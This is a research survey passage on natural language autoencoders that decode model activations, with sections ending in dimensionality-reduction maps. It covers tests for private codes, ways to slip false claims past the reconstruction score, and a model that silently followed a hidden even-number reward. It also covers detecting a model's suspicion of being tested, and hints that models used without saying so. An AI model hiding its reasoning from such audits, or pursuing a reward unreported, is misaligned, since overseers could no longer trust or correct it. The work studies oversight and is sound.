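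Denamganaï, who had predicted that the decoder and reconstructor would share a private dialect, ran a similar test on the same NLA. The test measured how far the rebuilt vector turned, as a fraction of the angle to a vector rebuilt from the description of a different activation. Paraphrasing by an outside language model turned it by a median of 2%, compared with 15% for shuffling the words. The rebuilt vectors identified the right activation among 40 candidates about 92% of the time, both before and after paraphrasing.

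About 5% of the paraphrases did much worse than the median, moving the vector more than a quarter of the way to an unrelated description, and nothing in their text distinguished them from the rest. The outside model also had to leave quotations unchanged. Descriptions often quote the last words of the source text, which can strongly affect the reconstruction, so the test may not have tried changing some of the most important wording.

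Denamganaï also found weak evidence of a shared convention. Replacing words in the descriptions with the decoder's own next choices did less damage than paraphrases that changed a similar amount of wording, even though the replacements might change the meaning and the paraphrases were supposed to preserve it. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.041) in a test with 60 conversations.

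Paraphrasing can reveal a code that depends on particular words, but all these edits would probably miss one that consistently substitutes one meaning for another. If a decoder and reconstructor had learned to use "Ohio" to mean Texas, as in the relabelling proof, a paraphrase or a French translation would still mention Ohio, and the reconstructor could still undo the swap. Finding that kind of code requires a reader that has not learned it.

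### Using a reconstructor from another model

Denamganaï swapped the reconstructors of the released Qwen and Gemma NLAs, so that each one processed descriptions from a decoder it had never trained with. Gemma's reconstructor cannot rebuild Qwen's activations, because it outputs 3,840 numbers and Qwen's activations have 3,584. Denamganaï therefore tested the reconstructors on the line-ups described earlier. Each reconstructor turned the description and every candidate account into vectors, then ranked the accounts by their cosine similarity to the description.

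The table compares gains over the shuffled baseline when the candidates were close rivals. A positive number means the decoder's own reconstructor did better than the outside one.

| Descriptions | True account | Own reconstructor's advantage | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | As written | −0.3 points | −7.4 to 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Paraphrased | −5.3 points | −18.3 to 8.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | As written | 12.2 points | 4.5 to 19.9 |
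| Gemma 3 12B | Paraphrased | −18.0 points | −31.9 to −4.8 |

Gemma's NLA therefore shows the sign of a private convention only with the original wording. With paraphrased accounts, Gemma's own reconstructor fell below its shuffled baseline, and Denamganaï has no explanation. Qwen's own reconstructor did worse than Gemma's on the easier task of identifying the right conversation from Qwen's descriptions. The gap was 15 points when the true account was paraphrased.

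Ranking is also an indirect test, and it would miss a consistent swap of meanings. Suppose the decoder and its own reconstructor use "Ohio" to mean Texas. Given a description that says "Ohio", the outside reconstructor would choose the false account that mentions Ohio. The decoder's own reconstructor would choose it too, because it would interpret "Ohio" as Texas in both the description and the accounts, so neither reconstructor would have an advantage.

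Rebuilding activations with an independent reconstructor avoids this problem. Dingeto used this method to expose the private codes in small models trained on artificial stories. For larger models, Denamganaï cites 2026 work by Audrey Anurin, who found that one model's reconstructor could still use descriptions from another model's decoder. The swap reduced reconstruction quality by an amount equal to roughly 20% to 60% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. Much of the information therefore seems to be in a language that both models share. The loss could come from private conventions or from the reconstructor being unfamiliar with the style of the descriptions.

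### Deleting claims

Deleting a claim from a description is a simple way to measure how much it contributes to the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed claims one at a time from descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations and measured the change in reconstruction error. Removing a true claim raised the error more on average than removing a false one. Removing a false claim related to the source text raised it more than removing an unrelated false claim, presumably because a false claim about the right subject still helps to reconstruct the activation.

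Both patterns were noisy for individual texts, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the reconstructor only a weak check on single claims. An auditor could not reliably tell a description's true claims from its false ones by deleting each in turn. Denamganaï proposes that future work apply a stricter test and check whether deleting a false claim improves the reconstruction, as it should if the score rewards truth. The existing result doesn't show whether it does, because false claims could still improve the reconstruction, but by less than true ones.

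A claim's position may matter as well as its truth. *Some observations about NLA explanations* found that, for Gemma 3 12B, deleting the last paragraph, which describes the final token, damages the reconstruction far more than deleting the rest of the description. If claims in that paragraph are also more often true, some of the apparent advantage of true claims could come from their position.

Deletion can also underestimate how much a repeated claim affects the reconstruction. If a description mentions Texas twice, removing either mention may have little effect because the other remains. A low score therefore does not always mean that the reconstructor does not use the information.

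### Flipping one claim

Dingeto's test of grounding changes a claim instead of deleting it. A language model picks out the specific claims in a description that seem important. For each one, a model then writes a copy of the description in which only that claim is different. The reconstructor predicts a vector from each version, and Dingeto compares both predictions with the original activation:

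score = (cosine similarity − floor) / (1 − floor)

The floor is the average cosine similarity between rebuilt vectors and the activations of other texts. Even unrelated activations can point in similar directions, so a poor reconstruction can look good unless the floor is subtracted.

For example, suppose the floor is 0.60 and the original description gives a cosine similarity of 0.90. Its score is (0.90 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60) = 0.75. If changing "Texas" to "Ohio" reduces the similarity to 0.84, the score becomes (0.84 − 0.60)/0.40 = 0.60. The score drops by 0.15, which exceeds all three of the audit's thresholds for a grounded claim (0.02, 0.05 and 0.10).

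The floor in the actual audit was about 0, because Dingeto used a centred version of cosine similarity, which removes what the vectors have in common before comparing them. With a floor of 0, the same change in similarity would lower the score by only 0.06, and the claim would count as grounded at a threshold of 0.05 but not at 0.10.

The result depends heavily on the quality of the edits. One language model that Dingeto tried changed the intended claim and nothing else in 68.4% of cases. Most of its bad edits also rewrote the surrounding text, which made claims look about seven times more grounded than they were. The model used for the final results made valid edits 99.3% of the time, and Dingeto filtered out the invalid ones.

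Masking the claim, or replacing it with neutral filler, takes less compute than flipping it because a model doesn't have to write a plausible alternative. The results of the two methods matched almost perfectly. Given a random pair of claims, one grounded and one not, masking ranked the grounded claim higher 99.7% of the time.

### How few details matter

Dingeto tested 1,517 claims from the released Qwen2.5 7B NLA, using ordinary web text. The descriptions scored 0.84 on average, but few of their specific claims affected the score.

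| Drop required to count as grounded | Grounded claims | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4.2% | 3.2% to 5.2% |
| 0.05 | 2.1% | 1.5% to 2.9% |
| 0.10 | 1.6% | 1.0% to 2.2% |

Random variation is unlikely to have caused many of these cases. When Dingeto made changes that should not have mattered, 95% of them moved the score by less than 0.017, which is below the smallest threshold.

The test probably misses some claims that the reconstructor uses, and Dingeto presents the 2% figure as a lower bound. In a related check, the reconstruction score identified a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the flip test missed grounded claims at the same rate, the true figure would be about 7.5%. This correction is rough because the check added topics to a description instead of changing claims, but it suggests that most details would still make little difference to the reconstruction.

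Dingeto argues that the reconstructor depends on the gist of a description. The masking results support this but do not prove it, because masking the content words removes the subject, the details and any information about the final token at once. The final token may account for a large share of the score here too.

Part of the problem may be that the activation lacks the details. Linear probes recovered specific facts about 6% of the time after correction for chance, compared with about 18% for the gist. Simple probes can miss information, so this does not show that the rest was absent. Dingeto also used the logit lens to look for the correct word in cases where the decoder had made a false claim. The correct word was among the top 50 candidates in 0.6% of cases at the layer the NLA reads and 10.1% at a layer near the end of the model. Reading a later layer might therefore recover some details,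 but not most of them.

The probe experiment also shows how easily a shuffled baseline can go wrong. Dingeto first paired each probe with the next activation in the dataset, but this baseline scored well above chance because neighbouring activations often came from the same document and shared many facts. Pairing activations from distant parts of the dataset brought the baseline down to chance.

### Grounding and truth

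One of Dingeto's artificial stories shows how much grounding and truth can differ. In the story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. She juggles and finds a bead after the point where Dingeto took the activation, so the activation could not have contained those events. The table shows what two decoders claimed and how much the score fell when Dingeto changed each claim. The first decoder described an ordinary target model, and the second described one that Dingeto had trained to keep the name, place and object easy to read.

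| Part of the story | Correct answer | Claim about the ordinary model | Drop | Claim about the modified model | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 | Mia | 0.33 |
| Place | Forest | Market | 0.10 | Forest | 0.32 |
| Object | Compass | Mirror | 0.11 | Compass | 0.33 |
| Later activity | Juggling | Painting | 0.14 | Juggling | 0.00 |
| Later discovery | Bead | Shell | 0.00 | Acorn | 0.00 |

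The first description scored 0.94 although four of its five claims were false. The reconstructor used three of the false ones. "Painting" had the largest effect, even though the activation was taken before any activity appeared in the story, so the word must have conveyed something else. An auditor who took a large drop in the score as evidence that a claim was true would have accepted the market, the mirror and the painting, and doubted the only correct claim.

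A small drop is just as hard to interpret, because true details can produce one as well as false ones. The reconstructor did not use "Shell", which was false, but it also barely used "Mia", which was true. The second decoder's claim about juggling was also true, but it had no effect because it was a lucky guess from a list of eight activities.

Even a claim that is both grounded and true may be a lucky guess, like "Austin" in the earlier example.

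Someone could also exploit the reconstructor's insensitivity to details to hide false claims in a description. In an experiment with Pythia 160M, Dingeto replaced true words in descriptions with false ones. A randomly chosen false word lowered the reconstruction score by 0.173 on average. When Dingeto instead searched for the false word that lowered the score least, the drop was only 0.022, about 87% smaller. The score is therefore poor at detecting false words that were chosen to keep it high.

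### Training the decoder or the target model

Dingeto tried rewarding the Qwen NLA for grounded claims in two ways, by training it on its best descriptions and by using reinforcement learning. Both raised the reward, but the share of grounded claims in the separate audit barely changed. The decoder had learned to combine and rearrange sentences in ways that changed how the reward counted them.

Bazzani and Mossing made descriptions more accurate by rewarding true claims, so Dingeto's conclusion that changing only the decoder does not help is too broad. Still, a decoder can only guess at details that the activation does not contain.

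Dingeto's alternative is decodability supervision of the target model, using the linear predictors that eliminated the private codes in the artificial stories. The method, called RECAP, adds the predictors' errors in reading the chosen facts to the model's loss:

total loss = next-token loss + w · prediction loss

The weight w sets how much text-prediction ability the model should give up to keep the facts readable. The predictors learn from facts about the text rather than from descriptions, so the decoder and reconstructor cannot lower the predictors' error by using a private code. Dingeto also tried training the target model to make its activations resemble their reconstructions. That failed because the model discarded the details that the reconstructions left out.

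In the artificial stories, RECAP raised the next-token loss by only 0.001 nats, the unit of loss when it is computed with natural logarithms. The increase was harder to determine for Pythia 160M, which Dingeto trained to track whether certain common words had appeared recently. For 64 words, the loss rose by about 0.010 nats, too little to distinguish from no change. That corresponds to an increase of about 1% in perplexity, a standard measure of a model's uncertainty about the next token. For 512 words, the loss rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats, which corresponds to an increase in perplexity of about 15% to 22%.

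The choice of training target also matters. In the first attempt with 512 words, the predictors achieved a low loss by always predicting that a word was absent, which is usually correct for a rare word. New probes could not recover the words from the activations. Giving more weight to cases where a word was present fixed this.

The descriptions improved less than the activations. On Pythia with RECAP, 44% of the words the decoder attributed to the text were there, compared with 6% for the ordinary model. The reconstructor still depended on many false words. A probe was more reliable than the description. Given one true and one false claim, it ranked the true one higher 96.5% of the time with RECAP and 82.3% without it. Against the carefully chosen lies, it still ranked the true claim higher 95.2% of the time with RECAP, while the probe for the ordinary model fell to chance.

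On a set of words that Dingeto had left out of the training, the probe did no better with RECAP than without it. When Dingeto continued to train the model without the predictors, most of the gain in readability disappeared within 250 steps. Applying them at every tenth step preserved most of the gain, so a developer would have to keep applying them throughout later training.

The model may also make little use of the facts that RECAP keeps readable. When Dingeto altered the activations at the layer where RECAP had made them readable, the model's behaviour hardly changed.

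## Changing the model's state and checking what follows

If a description is right about what a model is doing, changing the state it describes should change the model's behaviour predictably. Researchers have tested this by editing a description, rebuilding a vector from the edited text and adding the difference to the target model's activations. Replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" changed Claude Opus 4.6's rhyme about half the time. Researchers also change the model's state or situation and check whether the descriptions change to match. Descriptions of Opus 4.6 mentioned testing more often when there was more reason to suspect a test. In two smaller models, however, descriptions gave almost no information about whether a hint had caused an answer.

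### What an intervention can refute

A reconstruction score compares two vectors, so it does not depend on what the target model does next. Šekrst and Geld contrast it with the experiment in which researchers replaced Texas with California in the model's internal state and the model answered "Sacramento". That experiment would probably have revealed it if the model had not been using Texas to find the capital.

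Altering the state that responds to words like "sorry" would also expose a false account of it, because only the true account predicts what the model will do afterwards.

Such tests have taken a lot of work. For the Dallas question, researchers had to map the model's internal features for a single prompt, using a second network that imitates the model and is easier to inspect. One weakness is that the features came from the second network, although the researchers observed the effect of changing them in the original model. An NLA makes interventions easier because its reconstructor can turn any English text into a vector.

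### Changing a planned rhyme

In the couplet about the carrot, the description mentioned "rabbit" before the model had written the word, so the decoder could have either read a plan or made a good guess. To investigate this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, but left the carrot in the model's prompt.

The reconstructor turned the original description d and the edited description d′ into the vectors R(d) and R(d′). The researchers then added the difference to the activation h at the line break:

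Δ = R(d′) − R(d)

h′ = h + α · |h| · Δ / |Δ|

The strength α sets the length of the added vector as a fraction of the length of h. Suppose h is (2, 1, 2), which has length 3, and the two rebuilt vectors are (1, 0, 4) and (1, 3, 0). Subtracting the first from the second gives (0, 3, −4), which has length 5. With α = 0.5, the researchers would add a vector of length 1.5 in that direction, (0, 0.9, −1.2), giving h′ = (2, 1.9, 0.8).

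At strengths of 0.5 and above, Opus 4.6 stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit". The most common endings were "mouse" and "house", in roughly equal numbers, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a success rate of only about 50%, and some completions were partly incoherent, including one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried replacing the activation with the vector rebuilt from the edited description, rescaled to the same length, but this did not change Opus 4.6's rhyme. Replacement discards everything in the activation that the description missed, whereas adding a difference leaves most of it in place. On Claude Haiku 3.5, replacement consistently produced "mouse" when the researchers used an NLA for the layer where earlier work had located the planning. The choice of layer may therefore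 explain part of the failure on Opus 4.6. They also suggest that the plan may be spread over several tokens or the reconstruction may be too inaccurate.

The experiment shows that the state at the line break can affect a word the model writes much later. It is weaker evidence that the model had already planned "rabbit". The word "mouse" appeared throughout the edited description, so the added vector may have made the model more likely to write "mouse" regardless of what it had planned.

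### Changing a reward into a penalty

A second experiment avoids this problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a system prompt containing a line of code that rewarded even numbers, followed by a user's request for a random odd number between 0 and 100. Without the code, the model always gave an odd number. With it, the model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The descriptions did mention the reward, and they also suggested that the model was considering both odd and even answers and suspected an alignment test.

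The researchers decoded the token that closes the line of code, where the model strongly encodes the reward, and changed mentions of reward to penalty in the descriptions. They averaged the resulting difference over five descriptions, added it at that token only, and repeated the procedure ten times with new descriptions. The model gave odd numbers much more often than with a random vector, and every answer was still a number.

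The edit concerned rewards but changed the choice between odd and even, so the vector could not have worked just by making the edited word more likely to appear in the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured a belief the model held about the situation before it chose a number.

Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading. The difference vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may have responded as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers are penalized. In that case the experiment shows that the state affects the choice, but the state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards certain answers. This weaker conclusion is enough for an auditor who only wants to know whether the reward is influencing the model, but establishing that the model is deliberately pursuing the reward would take more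 evidence.

The edit could also have succeeded for a simpler reason. The model gives odd numbers by default, so a vector that only weakened its representation of the reward would produce more of them, even if the model did not represent a penalty at all. An experiment in which the edit had to move the model away from its default answer would be more convincing.

The original behaviour is also fragile. The share of even answers depends on the size of the reward and small details of the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who describe the setting as a toy, could not reproduce the effect through the public version of the model.

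### What a successful edit leaves untested

Subtracting one rebuilt vector from the other largely removes what the two descriptions share. In the numerical example, both rebuilt vectors begin with 1, but the added vector would be the same if both began with 7. A successful edit is therefore little evidence for the claims that the researchers left unchanged. For example, the description of the couplet included an invented sentence about a white jacket, which would have had little effect on the difference because it appeared in both versions.

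An edit can change the model's behavior as expected even if the edited claim was false. Suppose a description contains the false claim that a model is about to answer in French, and a researcher changes "French" to "German". Adding the difference between the two reconstructed vectors might well make the model answer in German, although it was never going to answer in French. The researcher could check for this by adding the same vector to states whose descriptions contain no claim about French. If it worked equally well there, its success would be evidence about the reconstructor's ability to turn English into vectors rather than about the original state.

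Experiments by Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, show that such edits can be specific and may depend little on the original description. Vitenko trained an NLA for Qwen3 1.7B, a small reasoning model that often stops partway through a mathematics problem to check its work. The last paragraph of each description predicts what the model will write next. Vitenko replaced that paragraph with one of two fixed texts. The "doubt" text predicted a sentence such as "Wait, let me double-check that", and the "continue" text predicted the next step of the solution.

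Vitenko added the resulting vector at a single paragraph break, with α = 0.25. The table shows how often the next paragraph began by expressing doubt, both for breaks where the model had originally continued normally and for those where it had written "Wait".

| Vector added | Originally an ordinary paragraph | Originally "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| From the doubt edit | 35.1% | 96.7% |
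| From the continue edit | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random, same length | 6.5% | 94.1% |

The doubt edit increased doubt where there was room to, and the continue edit reduced it. Because the two vectors came from the same procedure and had the same length, each is a good control for the other. But the effect is specific only at low strength. With larger vectors, even the control edits suppressed doubt.

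Vitenko then averaged the continue edits from 35 places in one solution to get a fixed direction, and added that direction at paragraph breaks while the model worked on other problems. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, this shortened the model's output by 45.8% and lowered its accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. In a related test on the easier GSM8K questions, random vectors did not shorten the output.

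This worked even though the NLA described reasoning text poorly, with an FVE of only 0.30 compared with 0.63 on web and chat text. One of the descriptions Vitenko edited to rebuild the direction quoted a sentence that was not in the solution. Directions built from other solutions were very similar, with cosine similarities between 0.93 and 0.999, perhaps because Vitenko used the same replacement text for all of them. Vitenko did not test whether handwritten text alone would work as well, so the decoder may have contributed nothing to the result.

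A random vector is also a weak control. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) studied models that had followed a false cue, a supposed expert's endorsement of a wrong answer. It tested whether the models used their internal representation of the cue when they later explained their answers. In the strongest case, a direction in the activations predicted the cue very accurately, and intervening on it had a larger effect than intervening on a comparable random direction. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled cue labels reproduced 61% to 76% of that effect, so most of the effect did not require information about which cue the model had seen.

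The equivalent control for the reward experiment would be to edit an unrelated part of the description, rebuild both versions and add a difference of the same length. Eftekharizadeh more generally distinguishes between information present in a model, components researchers can identify as important, states that affect the output when disturbed, and information the model uses. Evidence for one does not establish the others.

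Šekrst and Geld propose routinely editing descriptions to check claims about what a state does. An auditor would edit the claim and reconstruct a vector from each version of the description. If the two vectors were the same, the auditor would mark the claim as unverified. If they differed, the auditor would add the difference to the model's state and check whether its behaviour changed as the claim predicts. This test would need the control just described, because adding a vector can change behaviour even when the original claim was false. It might also leave most claims unverified, since Dingeto found that few specific claims in descriptions from one released NLA had a measurable effect on the reconstruction.

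### Moving films and users through an embedding space

The opposite test changes the vector and looks at the description. Tennenholtz and colleagues did this in 2023 with their decoders for films and users. In one experiment they mixed the embeddings of two films,

w = (1 − α) · w₁ + α · w₂

and had the decoder describe the result. When they mixed other films with *Forrest Gump*, the re-embedded descriptions were close to the vector for all mixtures, but tended to be less close for those farther from both films. PaLM 2-L and GPT-4, working from text alone, wrote descriptions of the mixtures that were much less consistent with the vectors.

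Tennenholtz and colleagues also moved film embeddings in directions that represent concepts. MovieLens users tag films with words such as "funny" or "terrifying", and the researchers used these tags to find a direction v along which each concept becomes stronger. The decoder then described w + αv, where w is the embedding of an existing film and the sum might represent a funnier version of it. The farther they moved a film, the less closely the re-embedded description generally matched the new vector. They expected this, because the new vectors lie outside the range of the training data.

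User profiles showed the opposite trend. The researchers ranked films using the decoder's profile of each user and compared the ranking with ratings predicted from the altered embedding. Agreement increased as they moved the embedding farther along a direction. They suggest that the altered users' tastes became more extreme and therefore easier to predict.

These experiments show that the decoders' text changed with the vector even when there was no real film or user to recall. But the scores measure overall closeness, so they don't directly test whether the description of a "funnier" film was funnier. A film embedding also isn't used in any later computation that could test the description. With a language model, researchers can change the model's situation as well as its activations.

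### Making a model more or less likely to suspect a test

To check whether descriptions track Opus 4.6's suspicion that it is being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed three things that should affect this suspicion and recorded whether descriptions from each transcript mentioned testing. An automated grader made this judgment and agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions they graded by hand.

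The researchers first compared tests with real use. They used seven alignment tests and nine capability tests. The examples of real use included coding sessions, randomly chosen conversations, and conversations flagged for harmful content or attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. The flagged conversations were a harder control because they can resemble safety tests.

Signs of awareness appeared in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 tests. On 7 of those 10, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. It wrote this in more than 5% of transcripts only on the blackmail test.

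The researchers based the 5% threshold on the coding sessions, where they found signs of awareness in 2 of 50 transcripts, or 4%. With so few transcripts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. Results just above 5% therefore mean little by themselves, while the 26% rate on SWE-bench Verified is harder to attribute to noise.

In the second experiment, the researchers added or subtracted their steering vectors for test awareness at every layer. On all six tests, adding the vectors increased mentions of testing in the descriptions and subtracting them reduced those mentions. This happened even on MMLU and GPQA Diamond, two sets of exam-style questions on which the model wrote nothing about being tested.

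The increase is not very surprising, because the activations given to the decoder presumably contained the added vector. It mainly shows that the decoder can report the idea of testing when someone has added it. The decrease is more informative because it suggests that the mentions of testing in unsteered transcripts depended on the same direction. On three alignment tests, subtracting more of the vector also steadily reduced the suspicions that the model wrote down, which connects the descriptions with the model's behavior.

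Claude rewrote the user prompts from eleven tests to make them more realistic. One GPQA problem had asked the model to identify an unknown compound from four options. In the new version, the user had just made the compound in a laboratory and wanted help with the same data. Descriptions mentioned testing no more often than before on all eleven tests, but several of the differences were within the noise.

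Šekrst and Geld object that a state encoding only how artificial a prompt looks would respond in the same way, and some of the examples the grader accepted strengthen their objection. The grader counted "Consistent with swebench task format" as a sign of awareness, but not "Indian chemistry exam format". The first phrase shows that the decoder associated the activation with a known benchmark. This is a reasonable clue that the model might suspect a test, but it doesn't show that the model believes it is being tested.

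A better experiment would separate whether a prompt looks artificial from whether the model has reason to believe it is a test. Researchers could include genuine requests that look artificial, and tests that look natural but that the model has other reasons to recognize as tests. A state that encodes artificiality would appear in the first group, while one that encodes a belief about being tested would appear in the second.

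Researchers could also ask the model whether the transcript came from a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer NLAs because a direct question lets the model combine clues that it had not combined while writing its answer, and because a deceptive model might lie. They speculate that a decoder is less able to make extra inferences because it receives only one activation. Other experiments show that decoders add knowledge and guesses of their own, so using a decoder at most reduces the problem of extra inferences.

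### The same text with different behaviour

A description can often predict what a model will do because it summarizes the text the model has read. For example, Vitenko's NLA used the word "Wait" in 43.6% of descriptions taken just before the model wrote a paragraph beginning with "Wait", but in only 1.7% of those taken before a paragraph with no sign of doubt. A careful reader of the solution might have made similar predictions. To find out whether descriptions convey more than the text does, researchers need cases where similar text leads to different behaviour.

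Vitenko created such cases by having Qwen3 1.7B and larger Qwen3 models read the same solutions. Each larger model differed from the 1.7B model at about 964 paragraph breaks in how likely it was to express doubt next. If the descriptions reflected this difference, they should have referred to doubt more often for the model more likely to express it. The rank correlation was positive but weak, between 0.07 and 0.19 depending on the larger model and how Vitenko scored doubt. Vitenko concludes that the descriptions mostly described the text. However, the NLA came from the small model and read the larger ones through an approximate linear translation, which may have lost some of the difference.

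Denamganaï ran a more direct test, using a question about the model's processing that has a known answer. The target models, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B, answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter and no written reasoning. Some prompts contained a hint, such as a professor's opinion, an answer in the question's metadata, code from a hidden grading function, or information obtained through unauthorized access.

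In one example, the correct answer was A, but Qwen chose B without a hint. When a professor recommended D, it chose D, so the hint had caused its answer. When the professor recommended B, it still chose B, so the hint had not changed its answer. The two conversations look alike because in both, Qwen chooses the letter named in the hint. Only Qwen's earlier answer without a hint distinguishes the two cases, and Denamganaï did not give the readers that answer.

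Denamganaï took the activation just before the model wrote its answer. Readers had to decide whether the hint had driven the answer or the model had reached it on its own. As a check, they also had to identify the type of hint in the prompt, a fact stated in the conversation.

A reader that knew the correct answers could do well by attributing every wrong answer to the hint. This is because hints that changed the model's answer always pointed to a wrong option, while hints that left it unchanged usually pointed to the right one. To remove this shortcut, Denamganaï also scored the readers on a set in which every hint was wrong. The table shows gains over the shuffled baseline, with cause measured on that set.

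| Target model | Evidence | Type of hint | Whether the hint caused the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Conversation, read by a language model | About 99% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | NLA description or activation, best reader | At most 2% | At most 8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Conversation, read by a language model | 99% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | NLA description or activation, best reader | At most 5% | At most 8% |

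None of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. They described the question, its subject and the fact that an answer was due. Replacing the descriptions with output from the logit lens did not help. Neither did using output from an activation oracle for Gemma, although the oracle received only a general request to describe the text.

The activations did contain at least some of the information. Denamganaï trained linear probes to distinguish answers that a hint had caused from answers it had not. The table gives the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen hint-caused answer above a randomly chosen answer that the hint did not cause, so guessing would give 0.5.

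| Target model | MMLU questions | WMDP questions, on hazardous knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.87 | 0.76 |

Knowledge of the correct answers does not explain this success. The probe scored 0.84, with a wide margin of error, on MMLU questions that Qwen got wrong without a hint, where the shortcut is useless. The probe had the advantage of training on labelled examples of this distinction. Denamganaï also chose from nine tokens the one where the probe worked best for Qwen, which probably inflates Qwen's results a little. Gemma's results at the same token were even better.

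The probes may have detected that a hint disagreed with the model's own choice, not that it caused the answer. In the cases tested, a hint caused the answer exactly when it disagreed with what the model would have chosen without it. Cases in which a conflicting hint did not change the model's answer would separate the two explanations. Either way, the activations contained information that would have helped readers and that the descriptions left out.

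One likely reason is that a hint's influence accounts for little of the variation among activations, so the decoder gains little by mentioning it. The choice of token may also matter. In the reward experiment, the descriptions mentioned the reward, but the researchers had chosen a token at the end of the relevant line of code. Denamganaï tested only one token per prompt. Descriptions from a token closer to the hint might have mentioned it, but they would still have had to convey whether the model later used the hint.

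### Corroboration by other methods

When researchers cannot test a claim by editing its description, they may still be able to check its consequences. For example, the early mentions of Russian in the language-switching case implied that Opus 4.6 did not need the word "vodka" as a cue to answer in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian.

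The faulty training examples they later found are stronger evidence, because neither the decoder nor the reconstructor helped create them. Retraining the model without these examples would test more directly whether they caused the behaviour.

Descriptions also helped the team trace a behaviour they call answer thrashing to training data. Opus 4.6 would repeatedly write a wrong answer, such as 48, even though its own calculations kept giving 24. The team already suspected that the model had memorized mathematics problems with incorrect answers, and the descriptions helped them investigate this.

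For the rigged calculator, the check used the model's internal features. The attribution graph contained features for "ends with 91" that were active across the original problem, before the tool call, and a feature for "ends in 92" at the tool's output.

The graph only estimates each feature's effect from gradients, and Šekrst and Geld regard such a graph as a hypothesis until someone intervenes on the features. Here, a researcher could suppress the features for 91 and see whether the model then outputs 492.

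Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared descriptions with sparse autoencoder features more broadly and found strong agreement. But the features usually stand for general concepts, while the claims in descriptions are often more specific. A feature for arithmetic would be consistent with a description that mentions 491 or one that mentions 492.

Šekrst and Geld point out that independent checks are easiest to find for ordinary behaviour and hardest for the behaviour auditors most want to detect. Someone can search for mistranslated training examples, but an intention to deceive may leave no comparable record. Researchers who study hidden objectives know the objective because they planted it, but auditors of a production model have no known objective to compare with.

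## Two-dimensional maps of embeddings and text decoded from them

A two-dimensional map draws each embedding as a point, so that people can see which items a model represents as similar. Two dimensions are too few to preserve all the distances in high-dimensional data, so these maps nearly always distort them. The two most popular methods, t-SNE and UMAP, often group related items correctly, but the sizes of the groups and the distances between them may be meaningless. SemCSE-Multi, a system from 2025, decodes text from any point on a map, including points where there is no item. Its decoder did much better with a vector recovered from a paper's map position than with another paper's embedding. However, the tests covered only positions where real papers belonged.

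### Why a plane cannot keep every distance

Any three vectors can be drawn on a plane without changing the distances between them, because they form a triangle, but a fourth may not fit. For example, four embeddings that are all at distance 1 from one another form a tetrahedron in three dimensions. On a plane, three of them can form a triangle with sides of 1, but the only point equally far from all three corners is the centre, which is 0.58 from each. The most even arrangement of the four is a square, whose diagonals are 1.41 times as long as its sides. Each point then seems to have two close neighbours and a more distant one, although the original distances were all equal.

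This distortion grows with the number of points. Points that keep a minimum distance from each other take up area, so the width of the map has to grow with the square root of their number. On a map of 10,000 equidistant embeddings, the farthest pair would be about 100 times as far apart as the nearest.

Single-cell genomics represents each cell as a vector of gene measurements. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) calculate that preserving all the distances among 10,000 cells to within 20% would take at least 1,842 dimensions. This figure comes from a result about arbitrary datasets, so data with a simpler structure could need far fewer.

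### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the data varies most. A PCA plot keeps the first two of these directions and drops the rest. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) explains that PCA keeps the most variance and has the smallest reconstruction error of all linear methods.

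For the six vectors (3, 0, 0), (−3, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0), (0, −2, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1), two-dimensional PCA keeps the first two coordinates, which account for 26/28 of the variance, or 93%. This share is also the FVE of the flattened vectors. However, the last two vectors both map to (0, 0), although they are 2 apart in the original space. As with text descriptions, the FVE can be high even when a distinction that matters to the reader is lost.

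PCA drops coordinates, which can shrink the distance between two points but never lengthen it. Two points are therefore at least as far apart in the original space as they are on the plot, and points that look close together may be far apart.

### t-SNE and UMAP

Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced t-SNE in 2008. It tries to preserve neighbourhoods instead of distances. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out the method as follows. For each embedding i, t-SNE turns its distances d(i, j) to the others into probabilities that add up to 1:

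p(j|i) = exp(−d(i, j)² / 2σᵢ²) / (sum of exp(−d(i, k)² / 2σᵢ²) over all k other than i)

The width σᵢ determines how quickly the probability falls with distance. The user controls it through a setting called perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours each point should have. If a point has eight equally likely neighbours and no others, its perplexity is 8. Typical values range from 5 to 50. A point in a sparse region gets a larger σᵢ than one in a dense region, so both have about the same number of neighbours.

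Averaging p(j|i) with p(i|j) and dividing by the number of points n gives one value p(i, j) for each pair. The map has its own version, computed from the positions y:

q(i, j) = 1/(1 + |yᵢ − yⱼ|²), divided by the sum of this expression over all pairs

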